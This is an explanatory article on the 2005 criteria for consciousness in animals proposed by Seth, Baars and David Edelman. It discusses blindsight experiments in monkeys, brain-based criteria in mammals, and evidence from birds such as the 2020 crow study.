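# The 2005 criteria for consciousness in animals by Anil Seth, Bernard Baars and David Edelman

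## Who wrote the papers, and what problem did they address?

The 2005 criteria for consciousness in animals are a list of properties of human consciousness that Anil Seth, Bernard Baars and David B. Edelman proposed to look for in other species. Consciousness here means experience of any kind, such as seeing a colour or feeling pain. They set out the list and their reasoning in two linked papers in the journal *Consciousness and Cognition*. *Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals* (Seth, Baars and Edelman, 2005) covers mammals. In *Identifying hallmarks of consciousness in non-mammalian species* (Edelman, Baars and Seth, 2005), they asked how far the same search could extend to birds and to cephalopods, the group of molluscs that includes the octopus.

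Researchers find out what a person is conscious of mainly by asking, but they cannot ask other animals. Seth, Baars and Edelman started from this problem. They thought that evidence from the brain would be easier to apply across species than evidence from speech, and most of their proposal follows from that view.

### The authors and their institute

David Edelman, who co-wrote both 2005 papers, is easy to confuse with his much better-known father, Gerald Edelman, who did not write either one. Gerald Edelman shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for work on antibodies, and later spent more than three decades on a theory of the brain. David Edelman talks about his late father's career in an episode of Baars's podcast, *#2 — Part 1*.

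Gerald Edelman ran The Neurosciences Institute, where the papers originated. He founded it in 1981 and was its director from that year, according to the Nobel Prize's *Gerald M. Edelman Curriculum Vitæ* (2018). The institute moved to La Jolla, in San Diego, in 1992. Seth arrived there in 2001 with a new doctorate, as he recalled in his obituary of Gerald Edelman, *Darwin's neuroscientist* (2014). David Edelman, whose doctorate was in palaeoanthropology, was a postdoctoral researcher at the institute from 2001 to 2006, according to The Third Way of Evolution's profile, *David B. Edelman*. Baars gave the institute as his address in a 2005 book chapter, *Global workspace theory of consciousness*.

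The institute was small, and on most days the whole scientific staff ate lunch together, with Gerald Edelman leading the conversation at one of the tables. His influence on the project is clear from the journal issue, which has a third paper between the two, by Seth and Baars, on his theory. But Baars also brought his own position. Before he took the San Diego address, he had argued in *On the difficulty of distinguishing between conscious brain functions in humans and other mammals* (2000) that the known brain correlates of consciousness go back at least to early mammals.

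### Accurate report

The standard behavioural evidence of consciousness in humans is accurate report, which means a subject's correct voluntary response about what he or she perceives. Pressing a button counts as much as speaking. Baars called it "broadly true" that people can accurately report what they are conscious of.

Researchers also use people's reports to find out how brain activity differs when a person is conscious of something. In a technique called backward masking, an experimenter flashes a word on a screen and immediately follows it with a scrambled image, so that the viewer's eyes take in the word but the viewer cannot report it. The experimenter then shows the same word without the mask and compares brain activity in the two cases. When Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues did this in 2001, the masked words activated the visual areas that handle words, while the words people could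 report also activated wide areas of the parietal and frontal cortex. By Baars's count, other groups had repeated the result more than a dozen times by 2005, using several methods.

The 2005 proposal rests on comparisons like this. Researchers use people's reports to identify the brain activity that accompanies consciousness, then look for the same activity in animals that cannot report. Any weight these brain signs have as evidence comes from the human reports.

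### The commentary-key experiment

Getting a report directly from the animal would be simpler, and one experiment came close to doing this. In *A Scientific Method for the Study of Animal Consciousness* (2006), a conference tutorial based on the two papers, David Edelman and Seth singled it out as an example of what careful behavioural work could do.

The background is a human condition called blindsight. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and each half of it serves the opposite half of the visual field. People with damage to V1 say that they see nothing in the affected part of the field, but when made to guess where a light appeared there, some do far better than chance. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* recounts that Larry Weiskrantz, who studied such patients,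 gave them "commentary keys" to press after each guess to indicate whether they had seen the stimulus. The keys let him measure patients' awareness separately from their visual ability.

In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig adapted this to macaques from which surgeons had removed V1 on one side. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes the two tasks. In the localisation task, the monkey touched a square in the middle of a screen to start a trial, a light flashed briefly in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward by touching the place where it had been. Monkeys with the damage got more than 90% of these trials right, even when the light fell in the affected half of the field. In the detection task, some trials had no light, and the correct response on those trials was to touch a large white square that stayed on the screen, on the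 side where the monkey's vision was normal.

Intact monkeys touched the light when one appeared and the white square when none did. The operated monkeys touched the white square when a light flashed in the affected field, classifying it as no light, although they had easily located similar lights in the other task. *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* (1997), a follow-up, found the same in all three of its monkeys, using lights well above the threshold of visibility.

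The experiment matters because it separates responding to a light from reporting it, which usually go together. The monkey's touch on the white square seems equivalent to a patient saying "I saw nothing". An observer who saw only the localisation task would have concluded that the monkeys could see well enough to act, and might also have concluded that they saw consciously. Skilled behaviour towards an object is therefore weak evidence that the animal experiences it.

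Researchers have disputed whether the monkeys really have blindsight. Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, pointed out that the argument assumes that lights which did not reach consciousness in the detection task did not reach it in the localisation task either. The detection task has a more complicated rule, which takes up more working memory. That could narrow the monkey's attention to its good side, so that it failed to notice lights it would have seen consciously in the easier task. Allen-Hermanson accepted that the original results could not rule this out, though he thought blindsight the better explanation, partly because V1 is an unlikely place to find a deficit in working memory. He also asked why a monkey with blindsight would have stopped touching the light in the detection task, since touching it would still have earned the reward.

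Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, ran a much better controlled version of Cowey and Stoerig's experiment. They noted that Cowey and Stoerig had used different displays in the two tasks, had tested the monkeys on them months apart, and had not compared the results with faint lights in normal vision or allowed for a monkey's bias towards one answer. Yoshida and Isa gave two macaques both tasks in the same session with identical lights, and the monkeys answered with eye movements. In the forced-choice task, a light always appeared in one of two places, and the monkey looked towards it. In the yes–no task, sometimes no light appeared, and the correct response was then to keep the eyes still.

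If a monkey detects the light on a share *p* of forced-choice trials and guesses between two places on the rest, its score is *c* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, so *p* = 2*c* − 1. If the two tasks draw on the same vision, the monkey should also detect a share *p* of the lights in the yes–no task.

| Condition | Forced-choice score | Expected in yes–no task | Found in yes–no task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected field, monkey T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
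| Affected field, monkey A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Faint light in normal field, monkey T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Faint light in normal field, monkey A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The monkeys missed far more lights in the affected field than expected from their forced-choice scores. Faint lights in the normal field produced no such gap, so dim vision in general does not explain it. The gap remained when Yoshida and Isa varied the proportion of trials with a light and used signal detection theory, which measures a subject's ability to tell light from no light separately from its willingness to say "yes". The result also counts against Kelly and Mole's explanation, because lights for the affected field appeared in separate blocks, with no targets in the normal field to draw attention away.

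It does not quite turn the monkey's answer into a report. Yoshida and Isa called the yes–no response "an economical decision" to obtain juice, whereas a human patient's answer is an introspective report of awareness. Their monkeys leaned towards "yes" in the affected field, while the long-studied patient G.Y. leaned towards "no" until researchers told him to guess when unsure. Researchers still read the monkeys' misses as absence of experience because people with the same damage, who behave in much the same way, say that they see nothing. That comparison is fairly good for a macaque, and more recently *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision revealed by a mouse model of blindsight* extended this kind of test to mice. Octopuses cannot be tested this way because they have no V1.

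### Sensory and higher-order consciousness

Researchers can also look for something like a report by testing animals for the abilities that make human reports so rich. They can teach an ape signs, or test whether a monkey knows when it is likely to be wrong. The second ability is a form of metacognition, knowledge of one's own mental states. Seth and colleagues argued against the common intuition that such tests are the best way to assess animal consciousness.

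Their reason depends on a distinction they took from Gerald Edelman. Sensory consciousness, which he called primary consciousness, is the experience of a present scene, including sensations such as the blue of the sea, a bird's song or a pain. Higher-order consciousness is awareness of being conscious, and it brings concepts of a self, a past and a future. An animal with higher-order consciousness must also have sensory consciousness, but an animal could see and feel pain without ever reflecting that it does so.

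Tests of language or metacognition therefore measure the wrong thing if the question is whether an animal has any experience at all. Most species would fail them, and a failure shows only that the animal lacks an additional ability or that the experimenter did not find a way to bring it out. An animal that passes may well be conscious, but it might pass a metacognition test by learning from reward alone to bet high on easy trials and low on hard ones.

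This objection mostly doesn't apply to Cowey and Stoerig's version of the commentary key. Weiskrantz's patients commented on their own seeing, but the monkeys only had to classify the screen as lit or blank, which is a judgement about the world and requires no concept of a mind.

### The theories behind the criteria

If behaviour is hard to interpret, researchers looking for sensory consciousness need to decide which features of the brain would indicate it. Seth, Baars and David Edelman based their choice largely on two theories, Gerald Edelman's and Baars's.

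Gerald Edelman applied to the brain an idea from his work on antibodies, which the body first produces in great variety before multiplying those that fit. In his theory of neuronal group selection, or Neural Darwinism, development before birth produces a varied stock of neural circuits. Experience then strengthens the connections in some groups of neurons and weakens them in others. Reentry coordinates the selected groups. Gerald Edelman and Gally (2013), in *Reentry*, define it as the ongoing two-way exchange of signals along reciprocal fibres between brain areas. On this account, separate areas process an object's colour, shape and movement, and the brain needs no central controller to combine them. The theory holds that sensory consciousness arises when reentry links current perception to memories of what has mattered to the animal before.

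*Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition* argues that reentry is too abstract to match to experimental results, and that nobody has observed the processes responsible for it. Edelman and Gally in effect reply with a large body of evidence, much of it about connections. It is well established that two-way fibres join the areas of the cortex to one another and to the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, but the idea that signals along these fibres produce experience is a hypothesis.

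Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi made the hypothesis more specific in 1998. They began from two facts that anyone can check by introspection, that each experience is unified and that it is one of an enormous number the person might have had instead. The brain process responsible should therefore be both integrated and differentiated. They proposed that it is a dynamic core, a large cluster of neuronal groups that, over a few hundred milliseconds, interact much more strongly with each other than with the rest of the brain. *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* adds that the core's pattern of activity must come, within less than a second, out of a very large repertoire, and that the areas making up the core change from moment to moment. They are mostly in the thalamocortical system, which consists of the cortex, the thalamus and the two-way connections between them.

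Baars started from psychology and computing. He pictured the brain as many specialised processes that work in parallel and mostly unconsciously. To explain how they share information, he proposed a global workspace, a capacity that makes selected information available to many of these processes at once. He compared it to a theatre in which a spotlight of attention falls on one part of the stage and a large audience in the dark receives what happens there. Consciousness of a face, for instance, lets the hippocampus store the episode and the amygdala respond to the expression, though Baars did not think either structure supports experience directly.

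The theories answer different questions, since one describes a kind of neural activity and the other a function, but Baars saw a "family resemblance" between them. For a list of criteria, they lead to the same predictions: conscious perception should involve widespread, coordinated activity in the thalamocortical system, and unconscious processing should stay local. Experimenters can test this in animals that can't report what they perceive in words.

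Gerald Edelman had also drawn up a list of his own, in a 2003 paper called *Naturalizing consciousness*. He sorted the features of conscious states into three groups:

- **General:** they are unified and constructed by the brain, yet enormously varied; they follow one another in time and keep changing; they bind the senses together, and they fill in gaps.
- **Informational:** they are about things, over a wide range of contents; they have broad access to other mental processes; they have a centre and a fringe, and attention can narrow or widen them.
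- **Subjective:** they involve feelings, including mood, pleasure and displeasure; they place the subject in a world; they bring a sense of familiarity or of its absence.

Several of these features return in the 2005 list. But people know most of them from their own experience, and an experimenter cannot observe them directly in an animal. As Seth described it, Gerald Edelman addressed this by matching each property of experience with a property of neural activity that would explain it. Seth, Baars and David Edelman needed the same matching to study other species. They listed features of experience alongside signs that researchers can record from a brain, such as the electrical rhythms of waking and sleep, and proposed applying the list to other animals.

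## Which properties did they propose, and do these show that mammals are conscious?

Seth and colleagues began with three facts about the human brain. Its electrical activity during consciousness is fast, irregular and low in amplitude. Consciousness depends on the thalamocortical system. Conscious events have widespread effects in the brain, while unconscious ones have mostly local effects. They added fourteen more properties, most of which describe experience itself or what it is useful for, but their argument about mammals relies mostly on the first three.

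### Fast, irregular electrical activity

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers have known since the late 1920s that the trace is fast, irregular and low in voltage in waking people, and slow, regular and high in voltage in deep sleep. In *On the difficulty of distinguishing between conscious brain functions in humans and other mammals*, Baars (2000) attributed the difference to the timing of single neurons. In deep sleep, billions of neurons in the cortex and thalamus fire in bursts and pause together, so their signals add up to large, slow waves. The same neurons fire irregularly during waking.

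The slow pattern also appears under general anaesthesia, in coma and in absence seizures, which are brief epileptic lapses of awareness. People report no experiences from these states. Dreams help to distinguish consciousness from being awake. Tononi and Koch (2008) note that people can dream vividly while almost cut off from their surroundings. The thalamocortical system is then active in much the same way as in waking.

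Baars reported the same contrast between waking and deep sleep in every mammal studied. Humans, monkeys and cats are so alike in this respect that sleep researchers use results from one species to interpret results from another.

There are exceptions among humans, though. Frohlich, Toker and Monti (2021), in *Consciousness Among Delta Waves*, reviewed cases of people who were conscious while their EEG showed large delta waves (one to four cycles per second), which usually accompany unconsciousness. Many people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder of development, have such waves while awake and responsive. Similar reports exist for Rett syndrome and some kinds of epilepsy. Frohlich and colleagues recommended that researchers also measure the signal's complexity, roughly how varied and unpredictable it is, before concluding that someone is unconscious.

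The patients show that slow waves do not prove the absence of consciousness. This weakens the case for mammals less than it might seem to, because that case infers the presence of consciousness from fast, waking activity. A counterexample would be a brain with such activity but no experience.

An experiment on rats comes closer to this. According to Medical Xpress (2019), Dinesh Pal and his team at the University of Michigan kept rats under continuous anaesthesia and gave them a drug that mimics acetylcholine, one of the brain's signalling chemicals. Some of the rats got up and moved around when the drug went into the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, but none woke when it went into the back. Yet the EEGs of the moving and the motionless rats were the same, Pal said in Neuroscience News' *How to tell if a brain is awake*. The team had measured complexity as well as slow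 waves and the connectivity between cortical areas, so the remedy that Frohlich and colleagues proposed would not have distinguished the two groups.

Either these measures do not track consciousness, or the observers, judging by behaviour, were wrong about which rats were conscious. Pal thought the measures might reflect the content of consciousness rather than its level, but added in Michigan Medicine's *How to Tell If a Brain Is Awake* that with rats "we can't ask them".

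EEG also averages activity over large areas of the brain. In another experiment, summarised by NEJM Clinician, researchers kept rats awake for four hours past their usual bedtime by giving them new objects to explore, and recorded from electrodes in the frontal and parietal cortex. The rats behaved as if awake and their EEG also indicated wakefulness, but small groups of cortical neurons seemed to be falling asleep, and the rats performed worse, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. The criterion therefore describes the overall state of a brain and may miss activity in parts of it.

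Newer methods stimulate the brain and measure its response instead of only recording its activity. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand but require different types of explanations* describes one such measure, the perturbational complexity index. A researcher applies a brief magnetic pulse to the cortex and measures the complexity of the response across the scalp. The response is long-lasting and complex in people who are awake or dreaming, including those who dream under the anaesthetic ketamine. The index is closer than the speed of the EEG to measuring what Gerald Edelman and Tononi thought mattered, a process that is both integrated and differentiated. Researchers have adapted it to rats and mice, which gives the 2005 proposal a better electrical test than Seth, Baars and David Edelman had.

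### Dependence on the cortex and thalamus

Most of the evidence that consciousness depends on particular parts of the brain comes from brain damage. Baars noted that very small cuts to the intralaminar nuclei, a group of cells in the thalamus, can abolish waking if they are made on both sides. Damage to less than a cubic centimetre of the reticular formation, in the brainstem, can do the same. But surgeons can remove an entire cerebral hemisphere without causing a coma. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has more neurons than the cortex, but damage to it has little effect on consciousness.

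The brainstem and the cortex seem to have different functions. Brainstem cells switch the forebrain between waking, sleep and dreaming by releasing chemicals over wide areas of it. What a person is conscious of depends more on the cortex. For example, damage to the primary visual cortex (V1) can cause loss of sight.

All mammals have a thalamus and a cortex. Edelman and Seth wrote that mammals have kept the basic structure of the thalamocortical system for some 200 million years. The similarity between the human and rat systems is therefore a homology, meaning that both species inherited it from a common ancestor.

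They also held that an intact thalamocortical system is necessary for mammalian consciousness, which is harder to defend. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* lists patients who remained conscious after losing a whole hemisphere, or after severe damage to the thalamus on both sides. One could reply that the damage spared the crucial areas, or that consciousness arises from many areas together, so that no single area is indispensable. Both replies are plausible, but they make the criterion vaguer, because "intact" can no longer mean undamaged.

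Bjorn Merker went further and argued that even humans can be conscious without a neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* reports his view but notes that most evidence and opinion give the neocortex a central role in human consciousness. If Merker is right, the criterion is wrong, but the case that mammals are conscious is stronger, because all mammals share the older brain structures that he thinks support consciousness. Baars had already accepted that the content of vision in early mammals may have depended more on the midbrain.

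### Widespread effects

The human evidence here comes from comparisons like Dehaene's with masked words, in which the words that people could report activated far more of the brain than those they could not. For other mammals, Baars relied on recordings from macaques during binocular rivalry. An experimenter shows each eye a different image, and the viewer sees them one at a time, in alternation, although neither image changes. Any neuron whose activity follows this alternation therefore reflects what the animal sees rather than what reaches its eyes.

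In early visual areas, some neurons responded to the visible image, some to the suppressed one and more than half to neither. In the inferotemporal cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects, Sheinberg and Logothetis found in 1997 that about 90% responded only to the image the monkey saw. This is good evidence that conscious and unconscious images have different effects in a macaque's brain, and that the difference grows along the visual pathway, but it does not show that the effects reach the whole thalamocortical system.

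In the human experiments, people who see a word also attend to it, remember it and prepare to report it, and each of these activates the brain. Later experimenters tried to avoid this problem by not asking for a report on some trials and inferring what people saw from physiological signs. Researchers still disagree about whether the frontal cortex is essential to consciousness or mainly supports later processes such as reporting. If it mainly supports later processes, the widespread activity is partly a sign of reporting, and a rat could be conscious of something that affected much less of its brain.

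The three authors were later more guarded about such signatures. In *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* (2013), a review they wrote with others, they said that researchers had not agreed on which brain states or processes are reliable signs of conscious processing.

### The other fourteen properties

Four of the remaining properties concern the contents of experience. These contents have a very wide **range**, including sights, sounds, feelings, mental images, inner speech and abstract ideas. They are **informative**, in that people stop noticing a signal, such as the hum of a refrigerator, once it provides no new information. They are **fleeting**, since one scene soon gives way to another. But they are also **stable**. For example, a table appears to stay still and keep its shape while the viewer's eyes and head move and the image on the retina changes.

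Other properties describe how the contents of consciousness fit together. **Sensory binding** joins the colour, shape and movement of a ball into one object. **Internal consistency** means that two incompatible interpretations do not enter consciousness together, with binocular rivalry as the standard example. **Limited capacity** means that people are conscious of very little at once. As Dehaene and Changeux (2011) put it, many other streams of processing continue unconsciously at the same time. A conscious scene also has a **focus and fringe**, with some things clear and others vague, like the feeling that a forgotten name is on the tip of the tongue.

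Other properties concern how experience relates to the subject who has it. **Subjectivity** means that only the subject has direct access to the flow of experience. **Self-attribution** means that experiences seem to belong to an "observing self". Baars (2003) connected this with parietal areas that support a first-person perspective on the visual world, and with prefrontal areas that interpret conscious events and use them to control action. **Allocentricity** means that people experience objects as located in a world outside them. **Reportability** means that people can accurately report what they experience.

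Last come two uses. Consciousness **helps with learning**, particularly of anything new, and it is **useful in voluntary decisions**.

Baars had already included several of these properties in his own theory. According to *Global Workspace Dynamics* (2013), he proposed in 1988 that conscious events are informative and internally consistent, have limited capacity, and interact with an implicit self. According to the same paper, nobody had yet satisfactorily explained why capacity should be limited.

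### Do the properties belong together?

Kotchoubey (2018), in *Human Consciousness*, criticised a list of sixteen such properties, the number Seth and Baars used in their companion paper. He argued that some overlap, such as involvement of the thalamocortical core and widespread brain effects, and that others seem to contradict each other, such as fleetingness and stability. He thought sensory binding makes sense only within a particular theory, and objected that the list leaves out intentionality, the fact that mental states are about something.

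The contradiction is the easiest of these to answer. Fleetingness applies to the whole scene, which lasts only a moment, while stability describes how objects appear in it even as the signals from the senses change.

The overlap matters more, because a long list looks like a lot of evidence. Suppose that *C* means "this animal is conscious", and that researchers find features *A* and *B*. The odds of *C* after both findings are:

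odds(*C*) × P(*A* | *C*) / P(*A* | not *C*) × P(*B* | *A*, *C*) / P(*B* | *A*, not *C*)

If any brain with *A* must also have *B*, both probabilities in the last fraction are 1, and finding *B* after *A* adds no evidence. The seventeen properties are therefore not seventeen independent pieces of evidence. For example, a comatose brain can have a thalamocortical system without widespread activity, but in healthy waking mammals the two almost always occur together.

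Overlap is less of a problem if the list is only meant to describe consciousness. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* later listed seven features, acknowledging that they partly overlap, and treated them as characteristic of minimal consciousness when they occur together. Seth, Baars and David Edelman could treat their own list the same way, as long as nobody adds up the properties to get a score.

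They have a weaker answer to Kotchoubey's objection about intentionality. Gerald Edelman's 2003 list included intentionality, but allocentricity covers only the experience of objects in the world, not being conscious of an idea. Kotchoubey's objections, however, concern what a theory of human consciousness should explain, not whether animals have experience. He assumed that animals capable of various forms of learning already have a "core consciousness".

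### Testing Neural Darwinism

Seth and Baars (2005) also used the list to test Gerald Edelman's theory of consciousness. In *Neural Darwinism and consciousness*, they asked whether the theory was consistent with each of the sixteen properties. Seth (2007) later justified this kind of test in *Models of consciousness* by arguing that a model of consciousness has to relate properties of the brain, such as fast irregular activity, to properties of experience, such as its unity.

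Neural Darwinism accounts for many of these properties quite naturally. Reentry between distant areas would produce fast, widespread activity and bind the features of an object. The dynamic core can enter an enormous number of states, which fits the range of conscious contents, but it can be in only one at a time, which fits limited capacity and internal consistency. The theory also links perception to memory, which gives consciousness a role in learning.

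Subjectivity is harder to account for. Gerald Edelman, quoted in Closer to Truth's *Edelman's Neural Darwinism and Reentrant Neural Circuitry*, said that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are the discriminations that the core makes among its possible states. This could explain why red feels different from green, but it's less clear why making a discrimination should feel like anything.

Seth and Baars concluded that the theory does well, and that no theory fully accounts for all the properties. The test is useful for finding gaps, but it is lenient. The properties were known before the theory was proposed, so explaining them required no risky predictions, and the global workspace theory also accounts for several of them. A good result also adds no evidence about consciousness in animals. Reentrant connections in rats would support the claim that rats are conscious only to the extent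 that reentry produces consciousness in humans.

### The list applied to a rat

In the table, "measured" means researchers can observe the property itself. "Indirect" means they can observe something that goes with it in people, but have to infer that the rat experiences anything.

| Property | What researchers can observe in a rat | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, irregular activity | EEG in waking and sleep | Measured |
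| Thalamocortical system | Anatomy and effects of damage | Measured |
| Widespread effects | Spread of activity after a stimulus | Indirect: the stimulus may be unconscious |
| Range of contents | Sights, sounds and smells it can tell apart | Indirect |
| Informativeness | Loss of interest in a repeated sound | Indirect |
| Fleetingness | How long a pattern of brain activity lasts | Indirect |
| Stability | Recognising an object from a new angle | Indirect |
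| Sensory binding | Learning that only a combination of cues brings food | Indirect |
| Internal consistency | Response to an ambiguous stimulus | Indirect |
| Limited capacity | Distraction by a second stimulus | Indirect |
| Focus and fringe | No accepted test | Inferred |
| Subjectivity | Nothing directly | Inferred |
| Self-attribution | Nothing directly | Inferred |
| Allocentricity | Hippocampal cells that fire at one place in a room | Indirect |
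| Reportability | Pressing a lever to classify a stimulus | Indirect |
| Help with learning | Learning across a delay between two events | Indirect |
| Use in decisions | Giving up a lever whose food has become unpleasant | Indirect |

Only two of the seventeen properties are plainly measurable, and both concern the brain. An animal may pass the behavioural tests by using information it does not experience, a problem that blindsight revealed. Some of the behaviours also have other explanations. Baars gave distractibility as evidence of limited conscious capacity, and mentioned that a giraffe bending to drink cannot watch for predators. But a giraffe with its head down has a poor view regardless of its conscious capacity. Kotchoubey suggested that people are conscious of one thing after another because complex behaviour has to happen in sequence; for example, nobody can turn left and right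 at once. If so, an animal's limited capacity may be better evidence about its body than about its experience.

### From shared features to shared consciousness

The argument that mammals are conscious starts from people's reports, which link consciousness to certain features of the brain. It assumes that the reports are accurate and that the features are tied to consciousness rather than to wakefulness or reporting. Evidence from dreams helps separate consciousness from wakefulness. The disagreement over the frontal cortex shows that researchers have not yet fully separated consciousness from reporting.

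The next claim, that other mammals have the same features, is well supported, but "the same" has to mean the same in the respects that matter. Baars recognised that mammals differ greatly in the size of the neocortex, but considered this irrelevant to alertness and sensory consciousness. He separated consciousness from intelligence for a similar reason. Humans learn words and pigeons navigate, but neither skill shows whether an animal sees or feels pain.

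Concluding that other mammals are conscious also requires assuming that these features are enough to produce consciousness. Showing that the thalamocortical system is necessary for consciousness would not establish this, just as a car needs fuel to run but won't run without an engine. Elton (1993) made a similar objection in *Human and Animal Consciousness*, arguing that sensations are not biologically basic, so shared physiology cannot by itself show that animals have them. On a view like his, humans might have something further that turns the same brain activity into experience.

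Baars answered this type of doubt by comparing animals with other people, and he put the burden of proof on the sceptic. Nobody can observe another person's pain, but people infer it from the person's behaviour and from the similarity between human brains. He thought that the evidence for other mammals was essentially identical, and that a sceptic should therefore either accept that they are conscious or doubt that other people are.

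"Essentially identical" is too strong, since other people can describe their pain and a rat cannot. But a sceptic who relies on this difference has to explain why language should matter to having pain and not just to talking about it. Infants cannot describe their pain, and some people lose most of their speech after a stroke, yet few would conclude that they feel nothing.

Baars also argued from evolution that consciousness is a basic biological adaptation, since mammals hunt, mate, feed and care for their young only when awake. This argument is weaker, because it shows that animals need to be awake to do these things but doesn't show whether the experience itself contributes.

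The evidence therefore makes it very likely that mammals have sensory consciousness, but does not prove it. The case is strongest for monkeys, because researchers have matched their brain activity to something close to a report. Baars was similarly cautious in the title of another 2005 article, *Subjective experience is probably not limited to humans*. Many researchers have since agreed. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) cite the 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, whose signatories held that all mammals have the neural basis for consciousness. However, *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (2025) finds that writers on the subject still often assume that only humans, or perhaps their closest relatives, are conscious.

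## How strong is the case for birds and cephalopods?

The argument about mammals depends mostly on the cortex and thalamus that all mammals share. Birds have a thalamus but no six-layered cortex, and an octopus has neither. In their second 2005 paper, Edelman and colleagues asked whether researchers could still find evidence of consciousness in animals built so differently. They concluded that the case is strong for birds and remains open for cephalopods. Later work mostly supports both conclusions, although the best evidence on birds is of a kind that nobody had in 2005.

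### The method

Edelman and colleagues proposed looking for structures homologous or analogous to the thalamocortical system. Researchers would also check whether brain activity changes as it does in people, for example between waking and sleep. They would also need behaviour that can substitute for accurate report, such as the monkeys' responses in the blindsight experiments.

Homologous structures are easier to interpret than analogous ones, because a shared origin gives some reason to expect a shared function. For an analogous structure, researchers have to show separately that it does the same job. But looking only for structures that resemble human ones can mislead. *A unified 3D default space consciousness model combining neurological and physiological processes* gives the example of the hippocampus, which has similar functions in birds and mammals despite large differences in anatomy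 and physiology.

David Edelman and Seth developed the method in a 2009 paper, *Animal consciousness: a synthetic approach*. The thalamocortical system had been the natural starting point in 2005, but here they proposed weighing anatomy, physiology and behaviour together, with human findings as the benchmark. They used birds as a near test case and cephalopods as a distant one. Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues, including David Edelman, add in their 2022 review *Cephalopod Behavior* that the 2009 paper linked consciousness to flexible behaviour. Weighing the three kinds of evidence together makes the method fairer to animals with unfamiliar brains, but it also leaves more to judgement, because there is no rule for how much similarity is enough or what to conclude when behaviour and anatomy suggest different answers.

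### What was known about birds

In birds, all three kinds of evidence pointed toward consciousness. The pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, has many areas that receive or combine sensory signals, and it exchanges signals with the thalamus. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* adds that birds share with mammals the thalamic reticular nucleus, a structure that inhibits and paces these signals. Birds also show the same broad changes in brain activity as mammals between waking, deep sleep and REM sleep, the stage in which people have most of their vivid dreams.

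Some birds, such as scrub jays, can remember what food they hid, where they hid it, and how long ago. In the 1990s, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson found that after a short delay the jays looked for worms, their favourite food, but after a delay long enough for the worms to rot, they went to where they had hidden nuts instead.

Parrots came closest to giving a spoken report. Irene Pepperberg taught an African grey parrot called Alex to use English words for colours, shapes and materials. When she showed him two objects and asked what was different about them, he could name the right category, even when the objects were new to him. Alex described the objects, not his experience of them, so his answers resemble a monkey's classification of a screen more than a patient's comment on his own vision. But his answers were far more varied than a choice between two buttons.

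Researchers had not yet linked these lines of evidence by recording from a bird's neurons while the bird reported whether it had seen something.

### The crow experiment

Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert provided this link in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020). They trained two carrion crows to report whether a grey square had appeared on a screen. The square appeared in half of the trials, with varying brightness. The crows detected nearly all of the bright squares but only about half of the faintest ones. Faint squares of the same brightness therefore produced both "yes" and "no" answers, so the image could not explain any difference in brain activity between the two answers.

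The crows had to wait 2.5 seconds before a red or blue cue indicated how to respond. A crow that had seen a square had to move its head if the cue was red and keep still if it was blue. A crow that had seen nothing had to do the opposite. During the delay, a crow could know whether it had seen a square but not whether it would have to move, so neural activity at that time could not be preparation for a movement.

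The researchers recorded from the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a region of the pallium with functions similar to those of the mammalian prefrontal cortex. Güntürkün (2021), in *The conscious crow*, reports that 262 of the 488 recorded neurons responded selectively during the task. Some began to fire when the square appeared, and their activity varied with its brightness but predicted the crow's answer poorly. Others fired mainly during the delay, and their activity did predict the answer. When a square was faint, the activity of these neurons changed only if the crow went on to report it. They also responded when there was no square but the crow wrongly reported one.

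Nieder (2021), in *Consciousness without cortex*, compared the crow results with an experiment on monkeys, in which visual areas responded to a faint stimulus whether or not the monkey perceived it. The prefrontal cortex showed a sudden, lasting rise in activity only when the monkey perceived the stimulus. In the crows, the NCL as a whole switched from mainly representing the brightness of the square to mainly representing the crow's answer.

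The delay neurons' activity might still reflect the crow's decision rather than its experience. The crow has to remember "yes" or "no" until the cue appears, and people can remember some things without being conscious of them. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* (Ehret and Romand, 2022) cites an experiment in which people unconsciously kept visual information in working memory for up to four seconds, longer than the crows' delay.

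A follow-up study by Wagener and Nieder in 2024 makes this explanation more plausible. They used the same task and found one group of NCL neurons that signalled the presence of the square and another that signalled its absence. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, point out that the crows had learned to report absence, which made it a meaningful category for them. A neuron that signals "no square" could be part of an experience of absence, but a crow would also need such a signal to remember its answer.

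This doubt applies equally to prefrontal activity in humans and monkeys, so anyone who accepts the monkey results as evidence of consciousness needs a further reason to reject the crow results. The obvious candidate is that crows have no cortex like ours.

### Consciousness without a layered cortex

Birds and mammals have evolved separately for about 320 million years. According to Nieder, the avian nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) grows from the ventral part of the embryonic pallium and the mammalian cortex from the dorsal part, and the two contain different types of neurons. The NCL is therefore an analogue of the prefrontal cortex, not a homologue.

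Also in 2020, Martin Stacho and colleagues found layers and columns in the parts of the bird pallium that process sensory signals, with a repeating circuit similar to that of the cortex. Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest that layers are useful for sensory processing because signals from the eye arrive as a map, and stacked layers can analyse each point on it in several ways. The NCL has no such layers or columns, so if it contributes to consciousness in crows, consciousness does not require layers.

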